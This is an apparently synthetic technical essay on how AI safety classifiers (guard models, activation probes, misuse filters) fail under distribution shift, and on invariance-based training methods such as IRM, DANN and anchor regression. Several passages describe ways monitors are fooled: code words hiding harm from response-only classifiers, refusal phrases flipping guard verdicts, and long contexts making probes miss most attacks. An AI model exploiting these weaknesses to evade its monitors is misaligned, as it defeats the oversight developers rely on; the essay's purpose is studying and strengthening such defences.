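# Invariant Representations in AI Safety Classifiers Under Natural and Adversarial Shift

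## Safety classifiers and the ways their inputs shift

A safety classifier is a program that scores text, or the internal state of a language model, for harm. The companies that run large language models such as Claude and Gemini use safety classifiers to catch requests for help with cyberattacks or weapons, and answers that would provide it. Developers train these classifiers on labelled examples from a handful of sources. The traffic the classifiers handle in use usually differs from those examples, so accuracy on the examples is a poor guide to accuracy on the traffic.

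### What the classifiers read

The names for safety classifiers overlap. A monitor is any classifier that runs alongside a deployed model, and a misuse filter is a monitor for malicious requests. A refusal classifier separates the requests a model should decline from those it should answer, and it need not be a separate program. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that developers usually fine-tune a language model (train it further, on a smaller dataset) on harmful queries paired with refusals, often mixing in harmless queries paired with helpful answers. The resulting model classifies requests by refusing or answering them. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind paper on detecting requests for cyberattacks, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) add monitors because they consider refusal training too easy to get around.

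Most monitors take text as input. A guard model is a language model adapted for monitoring. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes how an operator can use a guard's verdict to allow, block, log or reroute a request, or escalate it to a closer check. Some guards receive only the prompt, while others also receive the response. If the prompt sets up code words, the response can look innocent to a classifier that receives only the response. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore replaced the separate input and output classifiers of an earlier Anthropic system with an exchange classifier, which scores the response together with the prompt as the response is generated.

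An activation probe classifies text using a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers that the model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer. The simplest probe takes the activations at one middle layer, multiplies each token's list by a fixed list of learned weights, averages the results over all the tokens and converts the average into a score between 0 and 1. Since the language model computes its activations anyway, the probe adds very little computation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it takes about a millionth of the compute needed to use a second language model as the monitor. A text guard can be moved from one model to another, but a probe, as *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out, depends on the internal geometry of one particular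 version of one model.

### From a score to a decision

The operator acts on every input that scores above a threshold. Suppose a filter gives four harmful requests the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five harmless requests the scores 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. With the threshold at 0.5, it flags three of the four harmful requests, a **catch rate** of 75%, and one of the five harmless requests, a **false-alarm rate** of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false alarm but lowers the catch rate to 50%. The **AUC** ("area under the curve") does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful input scores above a random harmless one. In the example, the harmful request scores higher in 17 of the 4 × 5 = 20 pairs, so the AUC is 0.85, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

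The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Kramár and colleagues picked the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 on false alarms over ordinary traffic, 5 on missed attacks and 2 on false alarms over legitimate security questions that resemble attacks. Nearly all traffic is harmless, so even a small false-alarm rate affects many innocent users. Cunningham and colleagues instead fixed the refusal rate, setting their thresholds so that the classifiers would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. A flag need not lead to a refusal. In their cheaper two-stage system, a small classifier passes about a tenth of all traffic to a larger one, so a false alarm at the first stage only adds computation.

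A classifier with a high AUC can still miss many cases when its threshold is strict enough to keep false positives rare. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect high-stakes conversations, and their chosen design averaged an AUC above 0.95 on their development data. At a 1% false-positive rate, however, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases in their evaluation, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%.

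### Environments and distribution shift

An environment is one source of data with its own distribution, such as a dataset, a platform or a prompt format. Distribution shift means that the joint distribution P(x, y) of inputs x and their labels y, harmful or harmless, differs between training and deployment. Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation, picks the classifier with the lowest average error on the pooled training data, which does not guarantee low error on data with another distribution. The classifier may also fail without warning. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) cites a case in which a small drift in the inputs' representation severely reduced a safety classifier's accuracy while its confidence stayed high.

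In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) organized the field's inconsistent terms by which part of the joint distribution changes.

In *covariate shift*, new kinds of input change P(x), while P(y | x), the chance that a given input is harmful, stays the same. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts close to a million tokens long, in which a request appeared before, after or between whole code repositories. The surrounding code doesn't make a request for attack code less harmful, but a standard probe that missed about 10% of the short attacks missed 88% of the long ones. Updating the underlying model can cause similar failures in activation probes even when users' prompts don't change, because the same prompt now produces different activations.

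In *prior probability shift*, the share of harmful inputs, P(y), changes while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. McKenzie and colleagues used test sets that were half harmful and half harmless, which is convenient for measurement but very different from deployment. Take a filter with a 90% catch rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. If half of 10,000 requests are harmful, it flags 4,550 requests, 99% of them correctly. If only 10 of the 10,000 are harmful, it flags about 109, of which 9 (about 8%) are correct. Precision falls this far even though the catch rate, the false-alarm rate and the AUC are the same in both cases.

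*Concept shift* is a change in the relation between features and harm, P(y | x). A common cause, according to Sandoval and Topcu's *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), is that the company deploying a classifier may want a different policy from the one used to label its training data. For example, a firm that teaches network security will want to allow explanations of exploits that a homework helper should block. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call concept shift the hardest of the three kinds of shift. The reason, according to *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), is that the change comes from outside the learning procedure, and no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in what the labels mean.

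Some of these shifts are structured. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang et al., 2025) defines environmental change as a shift in which some features of the input change their relation to the label from one environment to the next while others keep theirs. The paper's example is a classifier of waterbirds and landbirds. If nearly all the waterbirds in training appear against water, the background predicts the label well in training but fails for a duck in a field. The bird's shape predicts the label in every environment, so a method can rely on shape if it can tell the bird from the background.

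### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes this failure in general terms. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data from elsewhere. In one example, a network seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions on that hospital's rate of pneumonia. The usual held-out test cannot expose such a rule. Geirhos and colleagues showed this by training a small network to tell stars from moons, with stars always in the top right or bottom left of the picture and moons in the other two corners. The network classified new pictures with the same arrangement very well, but did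 no better than guessing when the shapes broke that pattern.

The hospital token is a context cue, a feature that reveals which environment an input came from. Harm evidence, by contrast, consists of the features that bear on whether an input is actually harmful. Safety data contain many context cues, partly because of how people assemble the data. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) audited WildGuardMix, a widely used training set for guard models, and found that all 10,651 refusals among its responses to harmful prompts were labeled "unharmful". This is probably because dataset builders often get harmless responses from models with safety training, which tend to refuse, and harmful responses from models without it. A phrase like "I cannot fulfill your request" therefore reveals which kind of model wrote the response, but the rest of the response can still be harmful.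 When Feng and colleagues put a refusal phrase in front of harmful responses, a guard trained on this dataset reversed its verdict on more than a third of them.

Refusal training has the same problem in reverse. Xue and colleagues give the example of a harmful request that opens with "Can you help me" and asks for a video of fake customer testimonials. Because training pairs the whole request with a refusal, the model may later refuse innocent requests that share the polite opening or also ask for a video. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) represents a prompt as the sum of two signals, semantic intent and surface wording, but only as a conceptual aid, since real networks do not keep the two separate. *HaloGuard 1.0* warns that language can also become a shortcut. If a dataset uses foreign scripts mainly to disguise attacks, the script itself starts to predict harm.

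### Shifts that happen and shifts that somebody selects

The shifts described so far can happen without anyone trying to fool the classifier, as when a product starts to accept longer documents, the mix of users changes, or an operator rewrites its policy. The new distribution depends on how the classifier works only when an adversary is involved. *Strategic Classification* (2015) distinguishes drift due to unforeseen events from the work on adversaries who tamper with a learning algorithm's examples, for which spam and network intrusion are the standard applications. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016), part of the data is not drawn independently from a fixed distribution, because someone generates it to fool the classifier.

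Spam is the oldest and clearest example. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) describes how spammers respond to learned filters by misspelling words common in spam or adding "good words" common in legitimate mail. Adding a good word helps only because the filter treats it as evidence that the message is legitimate. If the filter's owner makes it ignore that word, the spammer has an incentive to look for another.

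A selected shift can take any of the forms above. Misspellings are new kinds of input, a large campaign raises the share of harmful messages, and good words break an association that held in training. A selected shift differs from other shifts in how the new distribution comes about, and this affects what a test can establish. Performance on last year's traffic helps predict performance on next year's if the causes of change stay roughly the same, but it is a much weaker guide to performance against a person searching for an input on which the classifier fails. That person's options are limited, because a spam message must still advertise the product and a disguised request must still get the harmful answer out of the model. An adversary's choice set is the set of input distributions the adversary can produce.

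### A toy filter

A small example makes the pull of a shortcut exact. A filter must sort requests, half of them harmful and half harmless, and it has two cues to go by. The content cue, say a mention of a specific piece of malware, is present in 80% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones. The context cue, say a role-play opening, is present on average in 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. The training data come in equal parts from two environments. In environment A the context cue's figures are 95% and 5%, in environment B they are 85% and 15%, and the content cue's figures are the same in both. Given the label, the cues are independent, so one can multiply their frequencies. For 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests this gives:

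| Context cue | Content cue | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Decision with fewest errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | 720 | 20 | flag |
| present | absent | 180 | 80 | flag |
| absent | present | 80 | 180 | let through |
| absent | absent | 20 | 720 | let through |

Ordinary training minimises average error, so the filter learns to flag each combination of cues in which harmful requests outnumber harmless ones. These combinations are the top two rows, which hold exactly the requests with the context cue. The filter catches 720 + 180 = 900 of the 1,000 harmful requests, a 90% catch rate, and flags 20 + 80 = 100 of the harmless ones, a 10% false-alarm rate, for a total of 200 errors. Using the content cue alone would produce 400 errors. Flagging only requests with both cues would produce 300, as would flagging requests with at least one.

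The content cue carries information but never changes a decision. The context cue shifts the odds by a factor of 9 and the content cue by a factor of 4, so when they disagree the decision follows the context cue. A filter that reports probabilities would still use the content cue to rank requests, giving 97% when both cues are present and 69% when only the context cue is, but with a threshold of one half its decisions would be the same. Training on A alone or on B alone leads to the same rule, with a catch rate of 95% in A and 85% in B. That gap is the only sign in the training data that the context cue is unstable, and average error doesn't measure it. The example is also less favorable than the definition Liu and colleagues use, which assumes that the stable features alone predict the label about as well as the whole input does, because here the stable cue is the weaker one.

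One proposed remedy is to remove the context cues from the classifier's representation of the request, so that it can decide only by evidence of harm. The toy filter would then use the content cue alone. Its rates would be the same in A and B, but we would have to accept a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%.

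## What it means for a representation to be invariant

A classifier turns each request into a representation Z, such as the averaged activations that a probe reads, and computes its score from Z alone. Removing the context cues means choosing Z so that it carries no information about the environment E. Researchers have formalized this idea in at least three ways, each a condition of statistical independence. The choice among them matters because the toy filter's shortcut satisfies one.

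### Three independence conditions

Two variables are independent, written ⊥, if knowing one does not change the probabilities of the other. **Marginal invariance**, Z ⊥ E, requires Z to have the same distribution in every environment. This is the most literal reading of "remove the context". Because the condition does not depend on whether requests are harmful, developers can check it on data without harm labels, but it can also rule out good classifiers. Suppose that half of the requests on one platform are harmful and only a tenth on another. A perfect classifier would flag requests in those same proportions, so its verdicts would carry information about the platform and violate the condition.

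**Class-conditional invariance**, Z ⊥ E | Y, where Y is the label, requires the distribution of Z among harmful requests to be the same in every environment, and likewise for harmless requests. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, note that a perfect classifier always satisfies this condition, however much the share of harmful requests varies. Any classifier that reads only such a Z has the same catch rate and the same false-alarm rate in every environment. But those rates can still be bad, because an encoding that maps every request to the same number also satisfies the condition.

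**Predictive invariance**, Y ⊥ E | Z, requires that requests with the same Z be harmful at the same rate in every environment. If a score of 0.8 computed from Z means an 80% chance of harm in one environment, it means the same in all of them. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, show that for two standard measures of error, this is equivalent to requiring that the same rule for predicting Y from Z be the best possible one in every environment. Invariant risk minimisation, one of the training methods in the next section, starts from the second requirement. Predictive invariance puts no constraint on values of Z that occur in only one environment.

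### The toy filter under each condition

Taking each of the toy filter's cues in turn, the role-play opening (context) and the mention of malware (content), as the whole representation gives these figures:

| | Context cue in A | Context cue in B | Content cue in A and in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requests that have the cue | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Share of harmful requests that have it | 95% | 85% | 80% |
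| Share of harmless requests that have it | 5% | 15% | 20% |
| Share of requests with the cue that are harmful | 95% | 85% | 80% |

The context cue satisfies marginal invariance because it is rarer among harmful requests in B than in A but more common among harmless ones, and the two changes cancel. It violates class-conditional invariance because its frequency among harmful requests falls from 95% in A to 85% in B. It also violates predictive invariance because a request that has it is less likely to be harmful in B than in A. The content cue satisfies all three conditions.

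Enforcing marginal invariance would lead a developer towards the shortcut. A filter that keeps both cues violates the condition, since the two occur together in 38.5% of requests in A and 35.5% in B, so the filter must drop one. A training method that minimizes errors will drop the content cue, which on its own produces twice as many errors as the context cue. The resulting "invariant" filter would use only role-play openings, whereas ordinary training at least kept the content cue for ranking requests.

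Kamath and colleagues analyse environments of the same form and consider how predictors perform at deployment. Their shortcut agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, and their stable cue agrees 75% of the time in both. Ordinary training produces a predictor that relies on the shortcut. In a new environment where the shortcut agrees with the label only 10% of the time, this predictor is wrong on 90% of inputs, and its squared error is about twice that of a constant guess. The predictor that uses the stable cue is wrong on 25% of inputs, as in training. If the shortcut's reliability can take any value, the stable-cue predictor and the constant guess are the only two that satisfy predictive invariance.

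The content cue satisfies all three kinds of invariance across A and B only because the two environments have equal shares of harmful requests. In a third environment, the cue might be just as frequent within each class while only a tenth of requests are harmful. Class-conditional invariance would still hold, but the cue would appear in 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20% = 26% of requests, which violates marginal invariance. Harmful requests would account for only 8 of those 26 percentage points, so a request with the cue would be harmful 31% of the time instead of 80%, which violates predictive invariance. In general, when the share of harm differs between environments, no Z can satisfy both class-conditional and predictive invariance unless it identifies harm perfectly. Class-conditional invariance is therefore the more realistic aim for a safety classifier that moves from a balanced training set to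 ordinary traffic. It preserves the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, but the operator has to recompute the probability of harm for each score.

### Counterfactual invariance

All three conditions concern whole distributions. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) defines a stricter condition that applies to single inputs. Let C be an aspect of the input that should not affect the verdict, such as whether a request opens with role-play. Let X(c) be the text as it would have been if C had taken the value c and everything else had stayed the same. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to C if f(X(c)) = f(X(c′)) for all values c and c′. For the toy filter, adding or deleting the role-play opening must never change the verdict. The filter that uses only the content cue meets this condition, and the filter that uses only the context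 cue violates it on every request.

C is not the environment, since every value of C can occur within a single dataset, and Veitch and colleagues warn against treating it as a label for the dataset. If E is the website a product review comes from, they see no reason to expect that the same review would have been equally good if its author had written it for a different site.

Datasets seldom contain the same request written both ways, so one generally cannot check counterfactual invariance directly. Veitch and colleagues instead derive an independence condition that every counterfactually invariant classifier must satisfy in ordinary data. The condition depends on the causal direction between the text and the label.

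- If the label causes the text, the classifier must satisfy f(X) ⊥ C | Y. A film reviewer, for example, has a star rating in mind and writes a text to explain it.
- If the text causes the label, and a hidden common cause links C to the label, it must satisfy f(X) ⊥ C. Readers who vote on whether a review is helpful do so because of its text, and the type of product may influence both the tone of the review and the votes.
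- If the text causes the label, and C and the label are linked only through the choice of which examples went into the dataset, the test is again f(X) ⊥ C | Y. This case carries a further assumption, that the association between C and the label is purely spurious: given C, the part of the text that C does not influence already contains everything the text can reveal about the label.

In the toy example, the label comes first and each cue then appears with a frequency that depends on the label, so the right test is f(X) ⊥ C | Y. The content-only filter passes this test. Among harmful requests, it flags 720 of the 900 that have the role-play opening and 80 of the 100 that lack it, which is 80% either way. Among harmless requests, it flags 20 of 100 and 180 of 900, or 20% either way. But the same filter fails the unconditional test f(X) ⊥ C, since it flags 740 of the 1,000 requests with the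 opening and only 260 of the 1,000 without. The two cues are correlated only because both are correlated with harm, so a developer who enforced f(X) ⊥ C here would penalise the filter for responding to harmful content.

Veitch and colleagues found the same thing in experiments with BERT, an early language model, which they fine-tuned on product reviews with a penalty for violating either the conditional or the unconditional independence. In one experiment, they added a meaningless suffix to the words "the" and "a" in a way that correlated with the review's score. They then switched the marking and counted how often the predicted label changed. Reviewers write the text to explain the score, so the conditional penalty is the matching one. It reduced the share of changed predictions to 1.4%, compared with 2.8% for the best result with the unconditional penalty. Strong versions of the unconditional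 penalty also made the classifier much less accurate. In a second experiment, the classifier had to tell whether a product was clothing, and the test swapped positive adjectives for negative ones. The mismatched penalty made the classifier more sensitive to the swap.

Safety data probably contain both causal directions. The text causes the label when annotators mark harmful requests in logs, but the label comes first when a developer hires people to write attacks or prompts a model to generate them. Veitch and colleagues place a well-known dataset of sentence pairs in the second category because its annotators wrote sentences to fit a given label. No single test of invariance is right for a training set that mixes the two.

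Passing even the right test is necessary for counterfactual invariance but doesn't prove it. The test compares distributions, so changes in the scores of individual requests can cancel out, as the context cue's changes did between A and B. C may also affect the score at values that never occur in the training data, which the test would miss. For classifiers that are counterfactually invariant, Veitch and colleagues prove a guarantee about new data. Suppose that the causal structure and the share of each label stay the same, and only the non-causal association between C and the label changes. Under some further conditions, the counterfactually invariant classifier with the lowest error in training also has the lowest error of any such classifier in the new environment.

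A classifier that isn't counterfactually invariant may do better, because counterfactual invariance discards everything that C influences, including text that would help in every environment. For example, an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, which is more helpful. A classifier that must ignore enthusiasm must also ignore the extra detail. Veitch and colleagues show that the invariant classifier is also the best choice in the worst case, but their result assumes that the association is purely spurious and that each value of C occurs with more than one label.

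### When the causal predictor is the safest choice

The strongest positive result about invariance comes from causal statistics. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, considers a predictor that learns from a few environments and then has to work in a much larger set of them, most of which nobody has observed. He looks for the linear predictor whose error is lowest in the worst environment of the larger set. If environments may change the inputs in any way and to any degree, without touching the label or the way the label depends on its causes, the answer is the predictor that weights each input by its direct causal effect on the label:

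b_causal = argmin_b max_e E[(Yᵉ − Xᵉb)²]

Here Xᵉ and Yᵉ are the inputs and the label in environment e, and b is the list of weights.

The toy filter shows why this is plausible. If the context cue's frequencies can take any value while the content cue's frequencies and the share of harm stay fixed, the content-only filter errs on 20% of requests in every environment. No other filter has a lower worst case, because in one possible environment role-play openings appear at random, equally often in harmful and harmless requests, and only the content cue is informative. The context-only filter would get every request wrong in an environment where all the harmless requests and none of the harmful ones had the opening.

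The content cue in this example protects the filter because its relation to harm is fixed, even though the cue is an effect of the label and not a cause. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015) proves a result that rests on the same kind of fixed relation. Suppose that the distribution of the label given some subset of the features is the same in training and in deployment. Over all deployment distributions with this property, no linear predictor has a lower worst-case squared error than the one that uses only that subset. Direct causes are the natural candidates for the subset because of a principle called modularity. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) states that the probability of the label given its direct causes stays the same in every environment where nobody has intervened on the label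 itself.

These results need several assumptions:

- The environment must not act on the label directly or change how the label depends on its causes. An operator who adopts a new content policy does exactly that, so the theory offers no protection against concept shift.
- Bühlmann's version assumes a linear model and squared error. *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023) extends it to nonlinear relations, for interventions of arbitrary strength on all the variables except the label.
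- The deployed inputs should resemble inputs that occurred in training. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, allow for hidden causes, but they show that once a shift takes the inputs outside the range of the training data, one needs strong assumptions about the shape of the relation, for instance that it continues in a straight line.
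- The relevant variables must be available to the predictor. Kamath and colleagues remark that for pictures of cows and camels such a causal model is unlikely to hold for the pixels, though it might hold for hidden variables behind them. The same presumably goes for the tokens of a request. A text classifier has to find the causal features before it can rely on them.

Protection against shifts of any size is also expensive if the shifts are in fact small. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, take up this problem. In their main example, a hidden variable H raises both the input X and the outcome Y:

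X = A + H + noise

Y = X + 2H + noise

A is +1 or −1 depending on the environment, and H and the two noise terms are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The causal slope, the effect of X on Y, is 1. Ordinary regression arrives at a slope of 1.67, because a high X suggests a high H, which raises Y further. Now suppose that in deployment something sets A to a new value t. It follows from the equations that a predictor with slope b has the expected squared error

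(1 − b)²t² + (1 − b)² + (3 − b)² + 1

With the causal slope the terms in (1 − b) vanish and the error is 5, however large the shift. For the other methods it depends on t:

| Method | Slope | Error at t = 1, as in training | Error at t = 1.8 | Error at t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 1.67 | 3.67 | 4.66 | 14.33 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 5 | 1.29 | 4.10 | 4.28 | 6.06 |
| Causal slope | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

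Anchor regression, the method in the middle row, minimises squared error but weights the part of the error predictable from the environment by γ. A weight of 1 gives ordinary regression, and in this example a very large weight gives the causal slope. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the weighted error equals the worst-case error over all shifts up to a strength set by γ. With γ = 5 in the example, the method is optimal against shifts of up to √5, or about 2.24. The causal slope does better than ordinary regression only when the shift exceeds 2, and better than anchor regression with γ = 5 only when the shift exceeds about 3.5.

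The toy filter has the same kind of threshold. The shortcut outperforms the content cue, even in the worst case, as long as the role-play opening appears in more than 80% of harmful requests and fewer than 20% of harmless ones. Whether removing a context cue helps therefore depends on how much the cue's frequency in each class can change, and an adversary may be able to change it a lot.

The direction of a shift matters as well as its size, because anchor regression protects only against shifts along directions in which the training environments already differ. When Rothenhäusler and colleagues shifted the hidden variable H instead of X, the causal slope did worse than ordinary regression at every strength of shift. *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023) analyses a later method of this family and gives conditions under which the method recovers the causal weights as the protection grows without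 limit. These conditions include that the environments perturb the inputs in every direction but not the label itself.

### The argument for invariance in four premises

The definitions and the worst-case result suggest an argument for invariant safety classifiers:

1. The training environments vary in the cues that will shift in deployment.
2. The training method removes those cues from the representation.
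3. What remains in the representation suffices to recognise harm.
4. The relation between what remains and harm is the same in deployment as in training.

Therefore the classifier will recognise harm in deployment about as well as it did in training.

Premises 3 and 4 alone imply the conclusion. Premises 1 and 2 explain how a developer could obtain such a representation from the training data, and are the main reason to expect premise 4 to hold for it.

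Premise 1 is necessary because independence from the environment can only expose a cue that varies with the environment. If role-play openings had appeared in 90% of harmful and 10% of harmless requests in both A and B, the context cue would have satisfied all three conditions. Ahuja and colleagues note that with a finite number of environments, predictors that do not rely on the causes may also appear invariant. More environments help, and Bühlmann observes that statistical tests identify the causes better when the environments differ more. But ten datasets that all use the same prompt format cannot show what happens when the format changes.

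Premise 2 is a claim about algorithms, and whether it holds depends on which invariance condition the algorithm enforces. Marginal invariance would have left the toy filter with its shortcut. The argument also needs premise 3, because a representation can exclude information about context by excluding all information, as the constant encoding does. Developers can measure how much evidence of harm remains in a representation by checking the classifier's accuracy on labelled data.

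Premise 4 can mean that the relation holds in the class-conditional sense, so that the catch rate and the false-alarm rate carry over to deployment, or in the predictive sense, so that the meaning of a score carries over. Training data cannot establish the premise in either sense. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues note that one can test whether a relation is the same across all the training environments, but not whether it will also be the same in a new environment. They call the second assumption strong, and they believe that without some assumption of this kind nobody can prove anything of substance about performance in an unseen environment. In their setting the unseen environment is only unknown, whereas a misuse filter also faces people who gain by making premise 4 false.

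## Methods that remove context from a representation

Premise 2 of the argument is that training removes the context cues from the representation. A developer can try to remove them during training, by adding a term to the classifier's training objective, or afterwards, by editing the model's activations. Both approaches require labels that record either which environment each input came from or which inputs contain a particular cue. The methods are designed to satisfy different independence conditions, so one may remove a cue that another keeps.

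### Training against a domain classifier

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, designed their method, known as DANN, for developers who have labelled data from one environment (the source) and only unlabelled data from another (the target). For a misuse filter, the source might be a public dataset of attacks and the target last month's traffic. The network has three parts. A feature extractor turns the input into a representation, a label predictor computes the label from it, and a domain classifier estimates from the same representation whether the input came from the source or the target. Training looks for a balance point of

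E = (label loss on the source) − λ · (domain loss on source and target)

Training adjusts the extractor and the label predictor to lower E. It adjusts the domain classifier to raise E, which happens as the classifier gets better at telling the domains apart. The extractor can therefore lower E by making the label easier to predict or the domain harder to predict, and the weight λ sets the balance between the two.

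Ordinary training software only minimises a loss, so Ganin and colleagues insert a *gradient reversal layer* between the extractor and the domain classifier. The layer leaves the representation unchanged in the forward pass. In the backward pass, which computes the derivatives used to update the weights, it multiplies the derivatives passed to the extractor by −1. Suppose one feature responds to role-play openings, which are more common in the target. Training adjusts the domain classifier to make better use of this feature, while the reversed derivatives cause the extractor to weaken it.

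The method rests on a bound from the theory of domain adaptation. Leaving out terms that shrink as the samples grow, it is

target error ≤ source error + d + β

Here d measures how well classifiers of a given type can separate source inputs from target inputs, and β is at least the lowest total error that a single classifier of that type can reach on the two domains. One can estimate d by training a classifier to separate the domains and computing 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is its error rate. The estimate is 0 for guessing and 2 for perfect separation. Ganin and colleagues demonstrated DANN with two interlocking half-moons of points as the source and the same points rotated by 35° as the target. An ordinary network misclassified some of the target points, but DANN classified all the points in both samples correctly.

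DANN encourages marginal invariance, since its domain classifier never receives the label. It can therefore fail to remove the toy filter's shortcut, which is equally common in A and B. Conditional versions match representations across environments within each class, but they require the class of each input in every environment.

### Invariant risk minimisation

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) gives an example in which matching distributions across environments would discard the wrong variable. A cause X₁ has variance σ², the outcome Y is X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and X₂, an effect of Y, is Y plus noise of variance 1. One training environment has σ² = 10 and the other has σ² = 20. Regressing Y on both variables gives X₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1), which is 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. Regressing Y on X₁ alone gives a weight of 1 in both, and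 the resulting rule is the only one whose error stays finite if X₂ later takes arbitrary values. But X₁ has twice the variance in the second environment, so a method that requires features to have the same distribution in both environments would reject it.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) aims at predictive invariance instead. It needs labelled data from at least two environments and a record of which example came from which. The method looks for a representation Φ and a final classifier w that solve a problem with two levels:

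minimise over Φ and w: Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ)

subject to: w minimises Rₑ(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every training environment e

Rₑ is the average loss in environment e, and w∘Φ means applying w to the representation. The outer level minimizes overall error. The inner level requires the same w to be the best classifier for this representation in every environment.

Checking the inner condition exactly for every candidate Φ would take too long. The version used in practice, IRMv1, lets Φ compute the score itself, fixes w at the number 1 and adds a penalty:

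minimise over Φ: Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w Rₑ(w·Φ) at w = 1‖² ]

The IRMv1 penalty measures how quickly the loss in each environment would change if every score were multiplied by a common factor near 1. Suppose a toy filter uses only the role-play opening, and assigns a 90% chance of harm to requests that have it and 10% to the rest. In A, where the true rates are 95% and 5%, more extreme scores would lower the loss, and the derivative is −0.11. In B, where they are 85% and 15%, more moderate scores would lower it, and the derivative is +0.11. IRMv1 squares the derivatives before combining them so that opposite signs don't cancel. For a filter that uses the content cue and assigns probabilities of 80% and 20%, both derivatives are zero.

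A filter that scores every request 0 also has zero penalty, because multiplying 0 by any number still gives 0. Arjovsky and colleagues rely on the ordinary loss term to rule out filters like this.

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for linear models, invariance across the training environments extends to all environments that leave the causes of the label intact, as long as the training environments are varied and numerous enough. With d input features and a representation of rank r, there must be more than d − r + d/r training environments. A representation of rank 10 computed from 4,000 activations would need more than 4,390. They call this requirement pessimistic, since two environments were often enough in their experiments, but they could not prove a similar result for nonlinear models.

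### The coloured-digits experiment

One of those experiments used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues labelled digits 0 to 4 as 0 and digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped each label with 25% probability. They coloured each picture red or green according to the resulting label, then switched the colour with a probability of 20% in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment. Ahuja and colleagues reused the design with 30,000 pictures in each training environment and 10,000 in the test environment.

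The digit's shape is therefore as reliable as the stable cue, and its colour as reliable as the shortcut, in the example that Kamath and colleagues analysed. The accuracies were as follows:

| Classifier | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey pictures | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Colour alone, by construction | 85% | 10% |
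| Best possible use of shape alone | 75% | 75% |

Ordinary training produced a classifier that relied mostly on colour and did far worse than guessing when the association reversed in the test. Compared with that classifier, IRM's accuracy was about 17 points lower in training and about 50 points higher in the test. Its test accuracy was still 6 points below that of the network trained without colour, so it probably still depended on colour to some extent.

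The task resembles the toy filter because about half the pictures are red in every environment, so colour alone satisfies marginal invariance. Arjovsky and colleagues note that matching representations within each class could in principle work as well as IRM here, because the label proportions and the distribution of digit shapes do not change.

Later attempts were less successful. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) adapted the task and ran the original code with two choices of training environments. Under one choice, each label's two colours appeared in a ratio of 60:40 in one environment and 40:60 in the other. IRM did no better than ordinary training with either choice, although a network trained on grey pictures did well. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports that IRMv1 had a loss of 0.69 in both training and testing on two versions of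 the coloured digits. A classifier that gives a probability of 50% for every input has the same loss, so the method seems to have arrived at the empty solution. With a different optimisation procedure, IRMv1 did better in training, but its test loss on one of the two versions was still 0.69, compared with 0.58 for a classifier limited to the stable feature. Kamath and colleagues found that IRMv1 also fails on variants of the task, most clearly when colour is the stable cue and shape the unstable one.

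### Penalising unequal errors

*Risk extrapolation*, in the version called V-REx, needs the same inputs as IRM but uses only the average loss in each environment. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) gives its objective as

Σₑ Rₑ + β · Var(Rₑ)

where the second term is the variance of the losses across environments. As β grows without limit, so does the objective, unless all the training losses are equal.

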